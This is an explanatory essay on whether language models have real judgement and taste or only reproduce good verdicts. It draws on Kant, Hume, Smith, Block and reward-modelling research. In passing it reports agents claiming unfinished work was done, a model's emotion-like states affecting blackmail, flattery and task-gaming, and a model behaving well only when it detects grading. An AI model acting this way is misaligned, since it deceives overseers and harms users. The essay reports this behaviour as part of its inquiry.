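# Judgement and taste in AI systems: whether models judge well or only reproduce the results of good judgement

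## What judgement and taste are, and what it means to reproduce only their results

Judgement is the ability to decide well in a particular case when no rule settles the answer. Taste is judgement of quality in things that people make or propose, such as poems, posters or research ideas. Both words now come up in discussions of language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models rank essays, choose between designs, advise on moral problems and propose experiments, and their answers sometimes match those of experienced people. Observers disagree on whether such matches show that the models have judgement and taste, or only that they can reproduce the answers that people with judgement would give.

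In an invented example, an author sends a magazine editor two openings for a short story about a woman clearing out her dead father's house. Opening A starts in the middle of a phone call, with the woman haggling with a removal firm over a piano that nobody in the family can play. Opening B describes the house in October light, in long, handsome sentences. The editor picks A. A colleague then gives both openings to a language model and asks which is better, and the model also picks A.

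"A" is a verdict, meaning the answer a judge gives, apart from how the judge reached it. The editor and the model gave the same verdict, but that alone doesn't show whether they reached it the same way.

### Rules, cases and taste

Immanuel Kant's 1790 distinction between two uses of judgement helps with the editor's half of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that in the determining use, a person already has a rule or concept and decides whether a particular thing falls under it. In the reflecting use, the person has only the particular thing and must find the concept that fits.

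Suppose the magazine refuses stories that open with a dream. Checking A and B against that rule is determining judgement, and it's usually easy. It's harder if the woman is half awake when she thinks she hears her father on the stairs, because it's unclear whether that counts as a dream. A second rule for applying the dream rule wouldn't help for long, because somebody would have to apply that rule too. Kant had already made this point in the *Critique of Pure Reason* and concluded that judgement is a talent people can sharpen by practice but cannot acquire by instruction.

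Choosing between A and B is mostly reflecting judgement. The editor has no checklist that A satisfies and B fails. She reads A, notices that the quarrel about money expresses a grief the woman never mentions, and so forms a new description of what the opening does. Kant applied reflecting judgement widely, to the classification of natural things, the formation of empirical concepts in general, and judgements of beauty. His account of taste, like David Hume's before it, starts from judgements of beauty. Judgement, in the sense of deciding well where no rule settles the answer, includes both the editor's new description and the awkward decision about the dream.

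Researchers who test models need a definition of taste that is easier to measure. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to tell good from bad under an explicit rubric of craft, coherence and fit to the brief. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with potential for long-term impact. It measures the judging part by how often a model picks the more cited paper from a matched pair. These definitions are workable, but under them any system that gives the right verdicts has the judging side of taste, however it reached those verdicts.

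Philosophers usually require more than a good verdict. *Aesthetic Judgment* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) says that a judgement of taste rests on felt pleasure or displeasure, and that the person making it also claims to be correct, which someone merely reporting a liking does not. According to the entry, people sometimes reach such judgements by induction or on someone's authority, but these cases still depend indirectly on a response that someone felt. For example, an intern who picks A because he heard the editor praise it is relying on her response, and his verdict is as good as hers even though he exercised no taste in giving it.

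### What "only reproduces the outputs" can mean

The intern is doing output reproduction, which means giving the same verdicts as a good judge without having the capacity the judge uses to reach them. Critics who say the same of a model may be making any of three different complaints.

One possibility is that the model has memorised the verdict. If the story came out years ago with opening A, and reviewers admired it, the model may return "A" much as it returns the capital of France. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the extreme case of a model that does addition from a giant lookup table of memorised problems and cannot do a sum outside it. An experimenter can test for memorisation by writing a new story and seeing whether the good verdicts continue. It is hard to make sure the test material is new, though, because the training text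 covers so much of what people have written. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the same difficulty in the work of the philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on tests of moral reasoning. According to May, the training text already includes the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them.

Another complaint is that the verdict follows a surface cue, a feature that often goes with quality but is no part of it, such as length, a famous name or coming first on the page. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes an image classifier that had apparently learned to recognise skin cancer but relied heavily on whether the photograph contained a ruler, which pictures of harmless growths were less likely to include. Wu and colleagues found similar cues in their own pilot test of 250 pairs, for which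 three human experts had supplied the right answers. The better item came first so often that always answering "first" scored 0.956, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A rule that looked only for a telltale word in the file names scored 0.912.

Experiments can also expose cues like these. A tester can swap the order of A and B, trim them to equal length, remove the author's name, and check whether the verdict stays the same. When Wu and colleagues randomised the positions in one subset of their pairs, the share of better items in first place fell from 0.916 to 0.495. But a tester can only control for cues that somebody has thought of, so showing that a model relies on no such cues is much harder than showing that it relies on a particular one.

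The remaining objection is that even if the model's verdicts are sound, on new stories as well as old ones, it still doesn't understand the story or care about it. (Brian Cantwell Smith calls calculation that lacks commitment to the world it is about "reckoning".) Understanding and caring need separate treatment because understanding, at least in a modest sense, affects verdicts. An editor who sees why A works would reconsider if a rewrite turned the haggling into small talk, but not if it changed the removal firm's name. May's moral examples work the same way. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week doesn't affect whether the lie is wrong. An experimenter can vary hundreds of details like these and check whether the model's verdicts change when they should.

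If two judges would give the same verdicts in every case anyone could devise, but only one of them cares about fiction, comparing their verdicts won't reveal which one. The difference can still be real, but neither side can win the argument about caring by citing test scores.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance from competence. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies it to machines. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They avoid the word "knowledge" because some people would reserve it for humans. In the editor's case, performance is how good her verdicts are, and competence is the capacity that makes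 them good, including in new cases.

Performance does not always reflect competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who does well by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails because of nerves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore cautions that the result of a single test neither establishes a capacity nor rules it out.

Sceptics about machine taste rightly insist that a model can pass a test without having the capacity being tested, like a student who cheats. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to that capacity, like a nervous student, but this gets less attention. Nobody would conclude that an editor has no taste because she chose badly late on a Friday, after forty manuscripts. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study by Hu and Frank, who tested models' grasp of grammar by asking them outright whether "Every child has studied" or "Every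 child have studied" was better English, and by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The probabilities often gave better results, so asking directly had missed some of what the models could do. Requiring an immediate one-word answer can have a similar effect, since models often do better on hard problems when they can write out intermediate steps.

Unequal conditions also distort comparisons between models and people. In an earlier experiment on deeply nested sentences, humans outperformed models, but only the humans had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the humans or better.

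Accounts differ on how much the method matters. Suppose the model judges openings by a procedure that no editor uses. Millière and Rathkopf would not count that against the model, provided the procedure is general and flexible enough to handle new cases. May's definition of moral competence is stricter, since it requires appropriate outputs that rest on morally relevant considerations. Real moral reasoning is hard to tell from an imitation by the answers alone (the facsimile problem). I expect the two standards to give the same result most of the time, because a procedure that ignores what makes openings good should eventually fail on some opening. They would give different results for a procedure that ignores those qualities and never fails, but it isn't clear that any such procedure exists for fiction.

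### From predicting text to giving verdicts

A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in a text. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the actual continuation more probable. The training text includes fiction, reviews, workshop advice and arguments about first lines. After this stage, a model can already complete the sentence "Of the two openings, the stronger is", and its completion will reflect what critics, both good and bad, tend to write next.

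The next stage is preference training, which trains the model further on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Developers use these comparisons because people, like the editor, recognise good responses far more easily than they can specify them. The developers then fit a reward model, which scores outputs, to a large collection of these choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

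The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If s_A and s_B are the scores of A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If two responses score 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 1/(1 + 0.45), or about 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 0.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores for the same prompt, unlike a mark out of ten.

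Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. The penalty here is about 0.37 if the annotator chose A and about 1.17 if she chose B, in which case training pulls the two scores closer together.

Small gaps can have large effects once the language model trains against them. Suppose the model itself could write A or B as an opening. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(β × gap), where β measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. With a gap of 0.8, the odds slightly more than double when β is 1 and rise about 55-fold when β is 5.

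A reward model returns a number. A model judge is a language model used to grade or rank work, so it can discuss both openings before choosing one. One system can fill both roles. Tong and colleagues trained a model judge to reason about pairs of papers before choosing between them, using 720,341 pairs in which citation counts determined the correct choice. They then used the judge's choices as the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas.

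### What a score records

The 0.69 estimates how often certain people would choose A, not how good A is, so it matters who those people were. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the choices came from labellers hired by the company. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions about edge cases, and customers supplied the prompts. The researchers explicitly do not claim that these were the right people to ask. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists a suitable level of education and excellent English among the qualifications for such work, but neither gives a person a fiction editor's judgement.

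*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that labels can also come from experts, other AI systems or automatic checks. The choice of pairs also limits what the reward model can learn. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn only coarse distinctions. Thousands of comparisons between competent prose and gibberish would be little help with A and B.

The 0.69 is also an average over annotators, usually read as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the assumption behind this reading, which is that every response has a fixed underlying value and annotators' choices vary because of their individual biases. This treats disagreement as noise around a right answer, but among readers of fiction it may be a real difference in taste.

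A reward model trained on choices that reflect such differences has no information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in the ideal case of unlimited data and unrestricted scores, the model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by the average share of comparisons each one wins.

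For example, suppose a hundred readers rank A and B along with a dull third opening, C. Sixty readers rank them A, B, C. The other forty can't stand A and rank them B, C, A. Opening A beats each rival by 60 votes to 40, for an average vote share of 0.6. Opening B gets 40 votes against A and all 100 against C, for an average of 0.7. The fitted scores therefore put B above A and imply that about 42% of readers prefer A to B, when 60% do.

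Halpern and colleagues write that the rule favours widely acceptable options over strongly supported ones, and that critics have long complained that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. This bias is awkward for a system that is supposed to have taste, and in the example it makes the October light win.

A wide gap between a reward model's scores also doesn't show that people agreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that developers commonly reduce several annotators' labels to a majority vote. It also found that reward models predicted similar gaps for pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference".

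So a model that matched its reward model perfectly would have learned to predict a particular crowd's verdicts under a particular averaging rule, which is quite different from having the editor's taste. The model may still be able to do more than reproduce outputs. Apprentice editors also learn from other people's verdicts, and one good way to predict verdicts on unseen stories is to learn what makes stories good. We therefore can't determine what the model learned just from knowing what its training rewarded.

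### The kinds of evidence

Judgement or taste may require something that good verdicts could never demonstrate, such as a stake in the outcome or first-hand experience of the work. Whether they do is a question for philosophical argument. Comparing a model's verdicts with human ones can show, for example, whether it picks the opening that editors pick, and how its agreement with them compares with their agreement with each other, but not whether the editors are right. Later outcomes can help with that, most clearly in research, where an idea that looked promising either works or doesn't.

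In tests of moral and professional judgement, an experimenter can change one consideration at a time and check whether the verdict depends on the considerations that should decide it. Researchers who study how models reach their verdicts try to find out what produces a good score, and so whether a model is likely to do as well on stories unlike those in the test. Observing models in use shows which mistakes get through when the editor hands over her pile of submissions, and whether anyone is in a position to catch them.

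## Philosophical arguments on whether a machine can judge

### Calculation and rules

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by looking for key words and returning stock replies. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Ned Block recounts in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program privately.

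Reactions like hers worried Weizenbaum, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage in which he denies that "judgment" is the proper word for a computer's decision. He argues that a computer decides by applying logic alone, that such a process can have only one outcome, and that a process with only one possible outcome is mere calculation, not judgement.

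This argument relies too heavily on there being only one possible outcome. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may choose opening A one day and opening B the next, and nobody would call that a gain in judgement. Conversely, if the laws of physics had fixed the editor's choice of A years in advance, she would still have read the page and noticed what the quarrel over the piano was about. Weizenbaum's argument also mixes two levels of description. A neural network follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but those aren't rules about stories, and the network may not contain any rules about stories.

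Weizenbaum had a better, ethical argument. He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and could get some of them right, but he thought they would always do so on grounds that no human being should accept. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he concluded that people ought not to give them tasks that demand wisdom. High test scores don't answer this argument, because he had already accepted that computers would sometimes be right. His doubtful premise is that their grounds would always be unacceptable. He based this premise on programs like ELIZA, and whether it holds for a language model depends on how the model reaches its verdicts.

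The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and, with his brother Stuart, in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that expert skill does not consist in following rules, even unconscious ones. For example, a learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor names. Years later she changes gear by the feel of the car, and on an icy hill she may do something the instructor's rule would forbid. If a passenger asks how she does it, she'll probably recite the old rule, though anyone who followed it strictly would drive worse than she does. Dreyfus also held that computers can only follow rules, so they could not have expert skill.

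That was a good argument against the programs of his day, whose designers interviewed experts and tried to write down what they knew. It is much weaker against neural networks, because nobody gives them rules for the skill. They adjust to examples, somewhat as the driver did. Dreyfus acknowledged this in the 1992 edition of his book and argued instead for a narrower claim, that a network without a human body and human needs would not generalise from its examples as people do. If he is right, models will go wrong on new cases in ways people find strange, which experiments can test.

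### Smith's argument from commitment to the world

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, agreed that neural networks succeed where rules failed, and still denied that they judge. He made the case at length in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and more briefly in Scientific American's *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

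1. To judge is to answer to the world itself, and not only to the representations of it that one happens to receive.
2. Answering to the world requires telling appearance from reality, and letting reality decide when the two conflict.
3. A system will defer to reality in this way only if the difference matters to it, so it must have something at stake.
4. AI systems work on the representations people supply, and nothing matters to them.
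5. So AI systems reckon, but they do not judge.

Smith illustrates the part about appearance with a cup of coffee. If the cup on his desk seemed to jump two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had knocked the desk, or that an earthquake had started. Cups don't jump, so he would treat the apparent jump as evidence of a mistake somewhere and try to find it.

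Smith makes the same demand of the categories people use. He calls dividing the world into objects, properties and relations "registering" it, and he thinks someone with judgement is always ready to find that the division itself is wrong. Suppose the magazine sorts its submissions into fiction and memoir, and a piece arrives that is plainly both. A clerk would file it under one or the other, but an editor might decide that the two categories were a bad idea.

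Smith discusses stakes using a phrase from the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that a thinker must "give a damn". Smith himself requires that the system be vulnerable to real threats.

It isn't obvious why judgement should need threats. An editor can judge an anonymous competition well even if she never learns who won and loses nothing by choosing badly. In law, a personal stake is a reason for a judge to step aside. Smith can reply that he means caring about getting it right, which is compatible with having no interest in who wins, and he does describe judgement as "dispassionate" in his definition. He can add that the editor learned to care about stories over a life in which plenty was at stake. But that only explains how people come to check their impressions against the world. Smith would need a further argument to show that nothing could do this checking without caring, because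 the coffee cup example doesn't show it.

Several recent papers defend the premise that AI systems only handle representations. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) applies Smith's conditions to ChatGPT and concludes that it has no notion of truth, because nothing connects its words to the world. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that a model's "judgment" is simply a probability distribution over the next piece of text, whereas a human judgement is a commitment. This describes the output correctly but doesn't explain how the model arrives at those probabilities. Yetman (2025) draws this distinction in *Representation in large language models*, replying to similar claims. Predicting text is the task a model performs, and many different processes could perform it.

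### How high a standard to set

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, takes another line against Smith. She calls his conception of judgement highly idealised and points out that people often fall short of it, as Smith himself admitted. Much of what people do at work is closer to reckoning. If humans have the capacity for judgement but use it rarely or badly, the bare fact that they have it tells us little about who should make a given decision. (When to rely on a model in practice is a separate matter, and on that, Pamuk thinks, Smith's standard settles much less than he supposed.)

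She also questions the source of Smith's standard. His emphasis on authentic engagement with the world comes from the existentialist tradition, and he doesn't defend it against rivals. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, needs good data and accurate calculation, so reckoning could be enough. Standards have also changed before. In the eighteenth century, people admired mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but they came to regard it as mindless once machines could do it.

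Pamuk's objection makes it harder to use Smith's ideal to separate people from machines. If tired and distracted people count as having judgement because they meet Smith's conditions to some degree, then we can also ask to what degree a machine meets them. But Pamuk doesn't show that any machine judges, and an ideal can be sound even if nobody fully meets it.

### Whether today's agents meet Smith's conditions

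Smith was writing in 2019, mostly about systems that classified inputs such as x-rays. Many language models now work as agents, issuing a command, receiving the result, and deciding what to do next. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a calendar that shows the wrong day. The agent guesses that the leap-year code is at fault, rewrites it, and runs the tests. They fail exactly as before, so the agent drops the guess and finds that the program has been using the wrong time zone.

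This is at least something like Smith's coffee cup example, because how things seemed to the agent conflicted with how they were, and the agent changed its account. Smith's account depends on how a system treats its inputs. He received the cup through his eyes and brain, and his example requires that he not simply trust what they delivered. This answers the objection that the test results are just more text, so the agent has only compared one representation with another. An agent that suspected the tests were broken, and found a way to check, would be treating them as fallible evidence about something else.

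Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, suggests that the word "belief" originally applies to somebody who engages with the world, finds something out, and changes what they do and say. AI systems come closer to this case as they interact more with the world, but Shanahan still urges caution because they work very differently from people.

The agents' record also gives reason for caution. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites several studies from the same year in which agents claimed to have finished work that they hadn't, or wrote reports that differed from the logs of their actions. An agent that reports a repair as complete when the log shows the tests failing has not deferred to reality. People also misreport their work, and a plumber who does so can still tell a dry floor from a wet one. But the studies count against the idea that feedback automatically produces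 the deference Smith wanted. How far agents defer to the world needs to be measured, and it may differ between tasks.

If the agent fails to repair the calendar, the programmer is annoyed, but it's much less clear what the agent loses. Mitchell (2026), in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, thinks that Smith's verdict still holds for language models. She argues that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake, though she presents this as her own view, not as proven. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) treats the question as more open, and holds that the strongest case for wellbeing in existing AI systems is for agents that observe, reflect and plan. If things can go well or badly for such an agent, it has stakes of a sort.

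Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, discusses a finding by Sofroniew and colleagues that patterns of activity inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 correspond to concepts of emotions. Altering these patterns changed how often the model resorted to blackmail, flattered users or gamed its tasks. So the model has internal states that play some of the role emotions play in people. Zare doesn't think these states give the model a stake in anything. She argues that having a stake requires something like a body, whose condition the system has to keep within limits, so that some situations are bad for the system itself. Current language models have nothing like this. An agent could therefore become very good at telling appearance from reality and still fail Smith's test.

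### Practical wisdom, character and experience

Aristotle gave an older reason for tying judgement to the kind of life a judge has led. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) explains that his tradition distinguishes between universal scientific knowledge, craft knowledge for making things, and practical wisdom (phronesis) for acting well in particular circumstances.

Suppose the author of the story about the dead father's house has recently lost her own father, and the story isn't good enough to publish. The editor has to decide how much to tell her. The editor knows that honesty and kindness both matter, but those principles don't determine what to put in the letter. A practically wise editor notices that this author will want to hear about the third page, where the story becomes vivid, and that a list of faults can wait until the spring.

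In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that young people can be excellent at geometry but don't seem to have practical wisdom. He explains that practical wisdom concerns particular cases, which people come to know only through experience, and that takes time. He also distinguishes it from cleverness, the ability to find the means to whatever end one has, which is dangerous in someone with bad ends. Good character makes people aim at the right things and affects what they notice. A vain editor, for example, might spend a whole letter to an author showing how well she reads. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

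To use this argument against machines, one must also claim that language models lack both experience and character. On experience, their training text contains more accounts of bereavement and of rejection letters than any editor will ever read. Aristotle would say that reading about such things isn't enough, because people acquire good habits by acting and living with the results. But in further training, models often do act and are then adjusted according to how well they did, which is at least structurally similar to forming a habit.

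Once a model is in use, the similarity weakens. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out that an agent without lasting memory can't retain traces of its failures between episodes or learn why its earlier reasoning went wrong. An editor who once sent a cruel letter, by contrast, remembers the reply. But developers can give agents memory that persists between sessions, so this limitation comes from the design of particular systems and is not an obstacle in principle.

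Another difficulty is that the model usually works from someone else's description of the situation. If the editor asks a model to draft the letter and doesn't mention the funeral, a tactful draft would be luck. In Zare's version of Aristotle, practical wisdom includes working out which features of a situation matter, as well as responding well once they have been picked out. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* goes further and suggests that AI may be unable to have practical wisdom because it isn't embedded in the networks of institutions where planners work. That conclusion seems hasty, because a planner who has just moved to a new city isn't embedded there either. She becomes embedded by attending meetings and making mistakes, and an agent could do some of this too.

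Character is harder to test. Zare argues that a system has character only if its dispositions are stable and belong to it over time, which she thinks requires continuity and a model of itself as well as the body-like stakes already mentioned. She doesn't claim to have proved that no other design would work. In practice, stable dispositions should survive changes in circumstances and incentives. If a model is tactful when it detects that a letter is being graded and careless otherwise, its dispositions aren't stable, but a set of graded letters would never reveal this. She adds that stability isn't enough for virtue, because a thoroughly stable system could have indefensible ends.

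### Wisdom as metacognition

A group of psychologists and computer scientists has proposed a less demanding account, on which engineers could start building wisdom now. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2024, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that wisdom is largely a matter of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. (One of them is Mitchell, who shares Smith's doubts about current models.)

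The paper treats wisdom as a way to handle problems that calculation can't solve because the values involved have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is too unlike anything that came before. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and with stories about what might happen, but these strategies often conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a leading cardiologist could follow the maxim "trust your judgment" or the equally sensible maxim of trusting people who know more. She consults a much more junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better.

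Johnson and colleagues argue that wise people handle intractable problems by managing their strategies well. Such people recognise what they don't know, look for the missing information, decide which strategy suits the case, and check that the result isn't absurd. Johnson and colleagues think current AI is weak at this, and cite models that invent an answer when they should admit ignorance. They also argue that these skills are ways of processing information, which engineers can build and measure. If so, machines could be wise without a body or an upbringing.

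To measure it, they suggest adapting tests that psychologists already use on people. The subject reads about a social dilemma and reflects on what should happen next, and raters score the reflection against preset criteria, such as whether it considers other points of view. For models, the dilemmas would have to be new and detailed. This is a better test than counting good verdicts because the scores would cover the reasoning as well as the answer.

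But a model could learn to write reflections that score well. It can easily write "I may be missing something here, and her sister might see it differently", but this proves little unless the model then finds out what the sister thinks. Johnson and colleagues note that an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They consider training models first to recognise when a situation calls for humility and then to act accordingly. That would help, because a tester can check the action. If the model says it is unsure of a patient's history, the tester can check whether it asks for the history and whether the answer changes its advice.

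The other objection draws on Aristotle's distinction between wisdom and cleverness. A good swindler has every skill on the list but isn't wise. He knows what he doesn't know, sees things from his victim's point of view, imagines how the plan could fail, and adapts to circumstances. He lacks the moral part of wisdom, which appears in the paper's own table of psychological theories. One consensus account in the table divides wisdom into moral and metacognitive halves, and the moral half includes balancing one's own interests against other people's and seeking the common good. Several of the other theories also include compassion or positive values.

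The paper replies that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, so wise machines perhaps would too. The "perhaps" is needed because the evidence comes from humans, who mostly grew up among people they cared about, and there's no particular reason to expect the same correlation in a machine with a different history. The paper also argues that giving machines the right reasoning strategies may be safer than giving them the "right" values, since people disagree about values and may later regret today's. That's a reasonable view about what to build, but it means conceding that reasoning skills don't determine a machine's goals.

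The proposal is still useful for judgement in the narrower sense of deciding well when no rule settles the case. An editor, for example, needs to know when a story is outside her experience, and whether to trust her first impression or reread. A machine could have these abilities, and testers could check whether it does. Whether it would also want the right things for the bereaved author is a separate question.

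### Block's lookup table

All the tests mentioned so far examine behaviour, and Block's 1981 paper contains the best-known argument that behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers who list every conversation, short enough to type in an hour, in which one party always responds sensibly, and who store the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and again prints the next line.

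The argument has two premises:

1. This machine would have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything typed within the hour.
2. It would have no intelligence of its own. (Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster".)

It follows that the capacity to reply sensibly isn't sufficient for intelligence, and that it matters how a system produces its replies. Block called this view psychologism.

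The same trick works for literary judgement. Suppose an expert compares 10,000 stories two at a time, and a clerk enters each verdict in a table. The number of pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

so the table needs 49,995,000 entries. With those in place, the clerk can give the expert's verdict on any pair from the collection without reading a word. Then story 10,001 arrives. Comparing it with the others takes 10,000 new entries, and nothing in the table helps to fill them in. If the expert was consistent, the clerk could have stored the same verdicts as a single ranked list of 10,000 titles, which is far more compact, but the list has no place for the new story either.

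New cases expose any table that somebody could actually make, but not Block's, which is complete by stipulation. If stories have exactly 1,000 words and use a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^4000 possible texts, nearly all of them gibberish, and about 5 × 10^7999 pairs. A table of all those pairs would already contain story 10,001. It could never exist, because the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block faces the same objection about conversations, for which he gives a rough figure of 10^1500, and replies that he only needs the machine to be logically possible. One conceivable case of a capacity without intelligence refutes the claim that intelligence simply is that capacity.

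Some philosophers reject the argument. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He compares the machine to a suitor reciting romantic lines that someone else whispers to him. The comparison arguably helps Block, because an observer who hears only the suitor's words can't tell that they aren't his own.

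### The functionalist reply

Functionalists define mental states by their role, meaning their causes and effects. On this view, judgement in people or anything else is just the capacity to take in a new case, respond to the features that matter, and change the verdict when those features change. A magazine might hire an editor because she has chosen well for years, including stories unlike any she had seen before, without examining her brain. If a model can do the same, functionalists argue, it would be arbitrary to demand something extra from it.

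Block accepts much of this. He imagines Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He says it would be crude human chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. His argument rules out only one kind of process, retrieving stored answers. He also rejects the idea that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. If people built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents contributed. So critics who say that language models owe everything to human writing can use Block's argument only if the models are retrieving answers.

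In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) connect Block's machine with the suspicion that language models merely repeat what they have stored. Yetman argues that the models must do more than this, and his best evidence is a study of the board game Othello. Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the layout of the board, and at its best it continued games with legal moves 99.99% of the time. They then trained it again on data from which they had removed a quarter of the possible games, and tested it on games of every kind. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, although a lookup table built from the reduced data would have had no entry for many of the positions.

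In another experiment Patel and Pavlick showed a model sixty examples pairing colour names with numerical codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they shuffled the pairs at random. Next they shifted all the codes together, which preserved the relations between colours but made every pairing unfamiliar. The model scored 36%. It seems to have used the structure of the colour space, since it could hardly have memorised the altered pairs.

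Yetman argues that a model would be doing more than looking up answers even if it were, as a sceptic might say, a fuzzy table that finds the nearest stored item when there is no exact match. Such a table has to represent features of its input and compare them, as when a translator that has learned the French for "kitten" handles the new word "kitty" by matching the letters they share. Yetman's argument seems right, but whether a system judges well depends a lot on which features it compares. A system that ranked stories by their resemblance to past prizewinners could rank a new story, but it would do so badly if it measured resemblance by sentence length. The Othello and colour results show that models can go beyond stored answers. However, legal moves and colour names have correct answers, and neither experiment shows what a model responds to when it prefers one story opening to another.

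Even if no language model is a table, the functionalist has to concede to Block that judgement depends partly on how a verdict is reached. His complete table gives the right verdict on every pair of stories anyone could submit, so a capacity to give right verdicts in new cases can't be the whole of judgement. The functionalist needs to add that the judge works the verdict out from the features of the story, which is sensible but is a condition on the inner process. Block made the same point against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who suggested amending the definition of intelligence to exclude systems that need impossibly large searches. Block replied that anyone who adopts the amendment has already agreed that it matters how the system gets its answers.

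Block also wanted his argument to cover a robot that uses a complete theory of your psychology to work out what you would say, and then says it. The robot can answer any new question without looking up the answer in a list, but he suspected that it still wouldn't be thinking your thoughts. He admitted that this part of his case was incomplete, and a functionalist can reasonably answer that a process which reproduces every step of someone's thinking is thinking.

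Block's more modest conclusion also applies to ordinary cases. He describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius until someone notices the method. A language model that repeats a memorised verdict on a famous story is doing much the same, but it may have to work out its own verdict on an unpublished one. So the same model may judge in some cases and only repeat a judgement in others.

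## Philosophical arguments on whether a machine can have taste

The rest of a chess game can confirm that a move was good, even if the player copied it from a grandmaster. But when a magazine editor and her deputy prefer different openings for an article, no result can settle which is better. Philosophers have therefore asked what entitles anyone to call one verdict of taste better than another. Many of their answers concern the judge, such as what she has felt and whether she has seen the work for herself. A machine could give excellent verdicts without meeting these conditions.

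### Hume's true critic

David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) starts from two common beliefs that are hard to reconcile. One is that beauty is a feeling in the observer, so nobody's taste can be wrong. The other is that some preferences are absurd. Hume compared calling the minor poet John Ogilby Milton's equal to claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

Hume thought that certain qualities in a work naturally please people, but that a defect in the judge can block the pleasure, much as a fever spoils the palate. He therefore took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of critics who are free of such defects and have delicacy, practice, experience in comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense.

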